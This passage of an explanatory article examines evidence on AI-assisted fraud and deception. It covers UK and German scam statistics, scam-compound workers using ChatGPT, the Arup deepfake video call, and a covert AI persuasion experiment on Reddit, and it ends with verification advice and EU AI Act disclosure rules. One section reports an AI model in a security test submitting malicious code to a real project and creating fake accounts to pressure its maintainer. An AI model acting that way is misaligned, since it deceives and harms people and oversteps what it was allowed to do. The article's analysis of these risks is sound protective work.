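| Impersonating a company's chief executive | £5.6 million | Lowest since 2021 |
| Romance | £39.2 million | Highest on record |
| Investment | £221.5 million | Highest on record |

Losses in the first three rows fell, although voice-cloning software had been cheap and easy to obtain for years. They would probably have risen if voice clones had made impersonation much more profitable, so the fall is fairly good evidence that convincing imitations had not caused a wave of such losses in Britain by 2025. It doesn't show that the imitations failed to convince people, because banks had also improved the checks made after a victim has been persuaded. One check compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account.

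Those checks are less effective against investment and romance scams, where the customer intends to pay the person who receives the money. AI may have contributed to the record losses from these scams, but the figures can't show how much. UK Finance counts a loss in the year it is confirmed, so some of the frauds recorded in 2025 began years earlier.

### What German police don't record

German police record "shock calls", in which a caller claims that a relative has caused an accident or been arrested and needs money at once. Cases of these and similar calls from supposed grandchildren fell from 6,658 to 4,798 in 2025, but losses rose to €49.0 million, according to Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* (2026). The average loss per case must therefore have risen by at least 39 per cent. Cases and losses both rose for calls from fake police officers, as Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's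 *Schaden durch falsche Polizisten stark gestiegen* (2026) also reports.

Either better voices or better choice of victims could explain larger losses per case. German crime statistics don't record the use of AI, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Individual cases are often no clearer. In July 2026 an 80-year-old woman in Kühlungsborn went to fetch €30,000 after a call from someone who sounded very like her daughter. On her way to hand it over she happened to meet her grandson, who called the police. The police statement doesn't mention AI, and nobody checked whether the voice was a clone or a similar-sounding woman on a poor line.

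The most widely repeated of the larger figures is an annual loss of €10.6 billion, which some accounts present as a German Federal Criminal Police Office and Europol estimate of AI fraud. Notebookcheck traced it to a June 2025 survey of 2,000 consumers by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a campaign group. The survey covered fraud of every kind, and neither police agency had made the estimate.

Such a survey would be a weak basis for a national total even if it had asked about AI. Germany has roughly 70 million adults, so with the simplest scaling, each respondent would represent about 35,000 people. One person who reported losing €10,000 would add €350 million to the total.

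### Inside the scam compounds

Alongside their week-long trust experiment, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in South-East Asia between 2022 and 2025. Insiders can describe AI use that victims never see. The group included 115 low-level workers, most of them victims of human trafficking, and 30 people in more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

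The researchers added detailed questions about AI only in late 2024, so their evidence on language models comes from 34 of the interviews. All 34 interviewees said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish rough drafts, translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish or French, and write replies to victims' messages that they pasted in. Managers banned Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. Scammers also routinely made brief video calls with a swapped face to "verify" their identity.

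Automation was much more limited. Fewer than 35 per cent of interviewees described trials in which a model wrote varied opening messages or helped one worker answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a system that ran a whole scam, or even the weeks spent befriending a victim, without people. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model's output.

Unanimous answers from 34 people are strong evidence that ChatGPT was common in the compounds they knew, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and several may have worked in the same places. The finding that 87 per cent of scam workers do scripted conversational tasks that a model could take over is similarly limited, because it comes from a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar.

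Most of the AI use these insiders described differs from what imitation tests measure. A person chose and sent each message, so a victim who asked "Are you a bot?" would have received a truthful "no". The model mainly let workers write fluently in languages they didn't know, so a scam could reach more people. Victims would rarely have a reason to mention AI when reporting the crime, so the American and British figures probably miss most of these cases.

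Gressel and colleagues expect scammers to fully automate the befriending stage as models become cheaper and police raids make large compounds riskier to run. They still expect senior staff to ask for the money themselves, because one mistake at that point can waste weeks of work. The incentives they describe are real, but the interviews ended in 2025 and can't show whether scammers have fully automated befriending since.

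### The Hong Kong video call

In the best-known fraud using AI imitations, the fakes had to do very little. In January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing until he joined a video conference with AI imitations that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about $25 million) and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

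Everyone in the conference except the worker was fake. Hong Kong police said the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public recordings of the real staff. The figures on screen asked the worker to introduce himself and gave him instructions, but did not otherwise converse with him, and the meeting ended abruptly. The criminals then continued the fraud by instant message, email and other means.

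A judge in an imitation test would probably have exposed these fakes with one unexpected question. The worker had little opportunity to ask one and good reasons not to. He thought he was meeting a senior executive about a supposedly confidential matter, and the presence of several familiar colleagues made it look like normal business. The setting and the executive's authority made the deception convincing enough to succeed with a less capable imitation.

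The fake video still mattered, since the message alone had made him suspicious. But this is one case, and it became famous because the loss was so large. It can't show how often such calls succeed, because companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts.

### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without saying that a language model had written them. Some accounts claimed to be people such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

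A poster who changes their mind can award a mark called a delta. In an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. But they did not randomly assign posters to receive human or AI replies. The human rate came from ordinary comments, and many commenters may have put in little effort. A delta is also a public gesture on a forum that encourages them, so it may not reflect a lasting change of opinion.

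The draft also stated that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This shows that covert accounts can take part in a busy forum for months without a public outcry. It is much weaker evidence that readers couldn't have recognised them:

- Nobody had warned the readers, and each of them saw only a few of the comments among many by real people.
- The researchers checked every comment before posting it, so they could hold back any that looked odd.
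- The forum discourages accusations of bad faith, so a reader with doubts may have kept quiet.
- Reddit had already removed some of the accounts before the researchers revealed the experiment.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025. They objected that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, broken the forum's rules on undisclosed AI, and invented traumatic experiences to influence people who might have lived through similar ones. They also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics commission. The researchers' instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Reddit's chief legal officer condemned the project and announced legal action.

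The researchers replied that the subject was important, that telling users would have made the experiment unrealistic, and that their checks kept harmful comments out. The moderators pointed to a study in which OpenAI had used existing posts from the same forum to measure persuasion without experimenting on its members. That method can compare how persuasive arguments are, but it can't test whether covert accounts would go unnoticed. The need for secrecy explains the lack of warning, but it doesn't justify the false personal histories, which the researchers could have left out. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

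### When a model starts the deception

In all these cases, people decided whom to deceive and why, and used AI as a tool. A model can also begin to deceive someone to complete a task it has been given. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute security test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in its own assessment, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

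### Checks that work however good the fake is

Harmful-content filters are little help against romance scams. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used filters on such conversations, and none of the conversations were flagged, because friendly messages are harmless in themselves. Listening for faults in a voice is also unreliable, and may add to people's growing distrust of real recordings. It is better to confirm a request through a channel the deceiver doesn't control.

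German police advise people who get a suspicious phone call to hang up and contact the supposed caller, or someone else they trust, on a number they already know. Notebookcheck adds that they should take the number from their own address book rather than press redial, since the number on the screen may be fake. A code word or a personal question can also help, but scammers often respond to questions by crying, rushing the person or passing the phone to a supposed lawyer, so it is safer to hang up first.

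Calling the chief financial officer's usual number would probably have stopped the Hong Kong fraud before the first transfer. In Kühlungsborn, the chance meeting with the grandson stopped the fraud there. No experiment seems to have measured how often frightened people call back, and if the relative doesn't answer, they still can't tell whether the caller's story is true.

The method is also of little use when the deceiver isn't posing as someone the victim already knows. A person courted online for weeks has only the scammer's number. Investment scams account for about 71 per cent of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, and many of their victims deal with a stranger or a fake company. A victim can still check whether the financial regulator has authorised the firm, and bank staff can intervene without having to judge whether a voice or video is real. According to UK Finance, a British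 scheme that trains branch staff to recognise likely victims and call the police prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025.

The law can require honest users of AI to disclose it. The transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not the duty to disclose a cloned voice. Companies whose AI systems talk to people must design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, places or events, must disclose that the material is artificial. The Bavarian consumer advice centre, quoted by Notebookcheck, says that this expressly covers calls and voice messages with cloned voices.

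The deepfake rule exempts people who use AI for purely private purposes. Published text needs a label only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Authorities can fine violators up to €15 million, or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, but fines are of little use against anonymous callers abroad.

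Fraudsters are the callers least likely to comply with a labelling rule, because a label would give the fraud away. If people come to expect labels from honest companies, they may trust an unlabelled voice more than they should. Tatjana Halm of the Bavarian centre therefore warns that the absence of a label does not guarantee safety.
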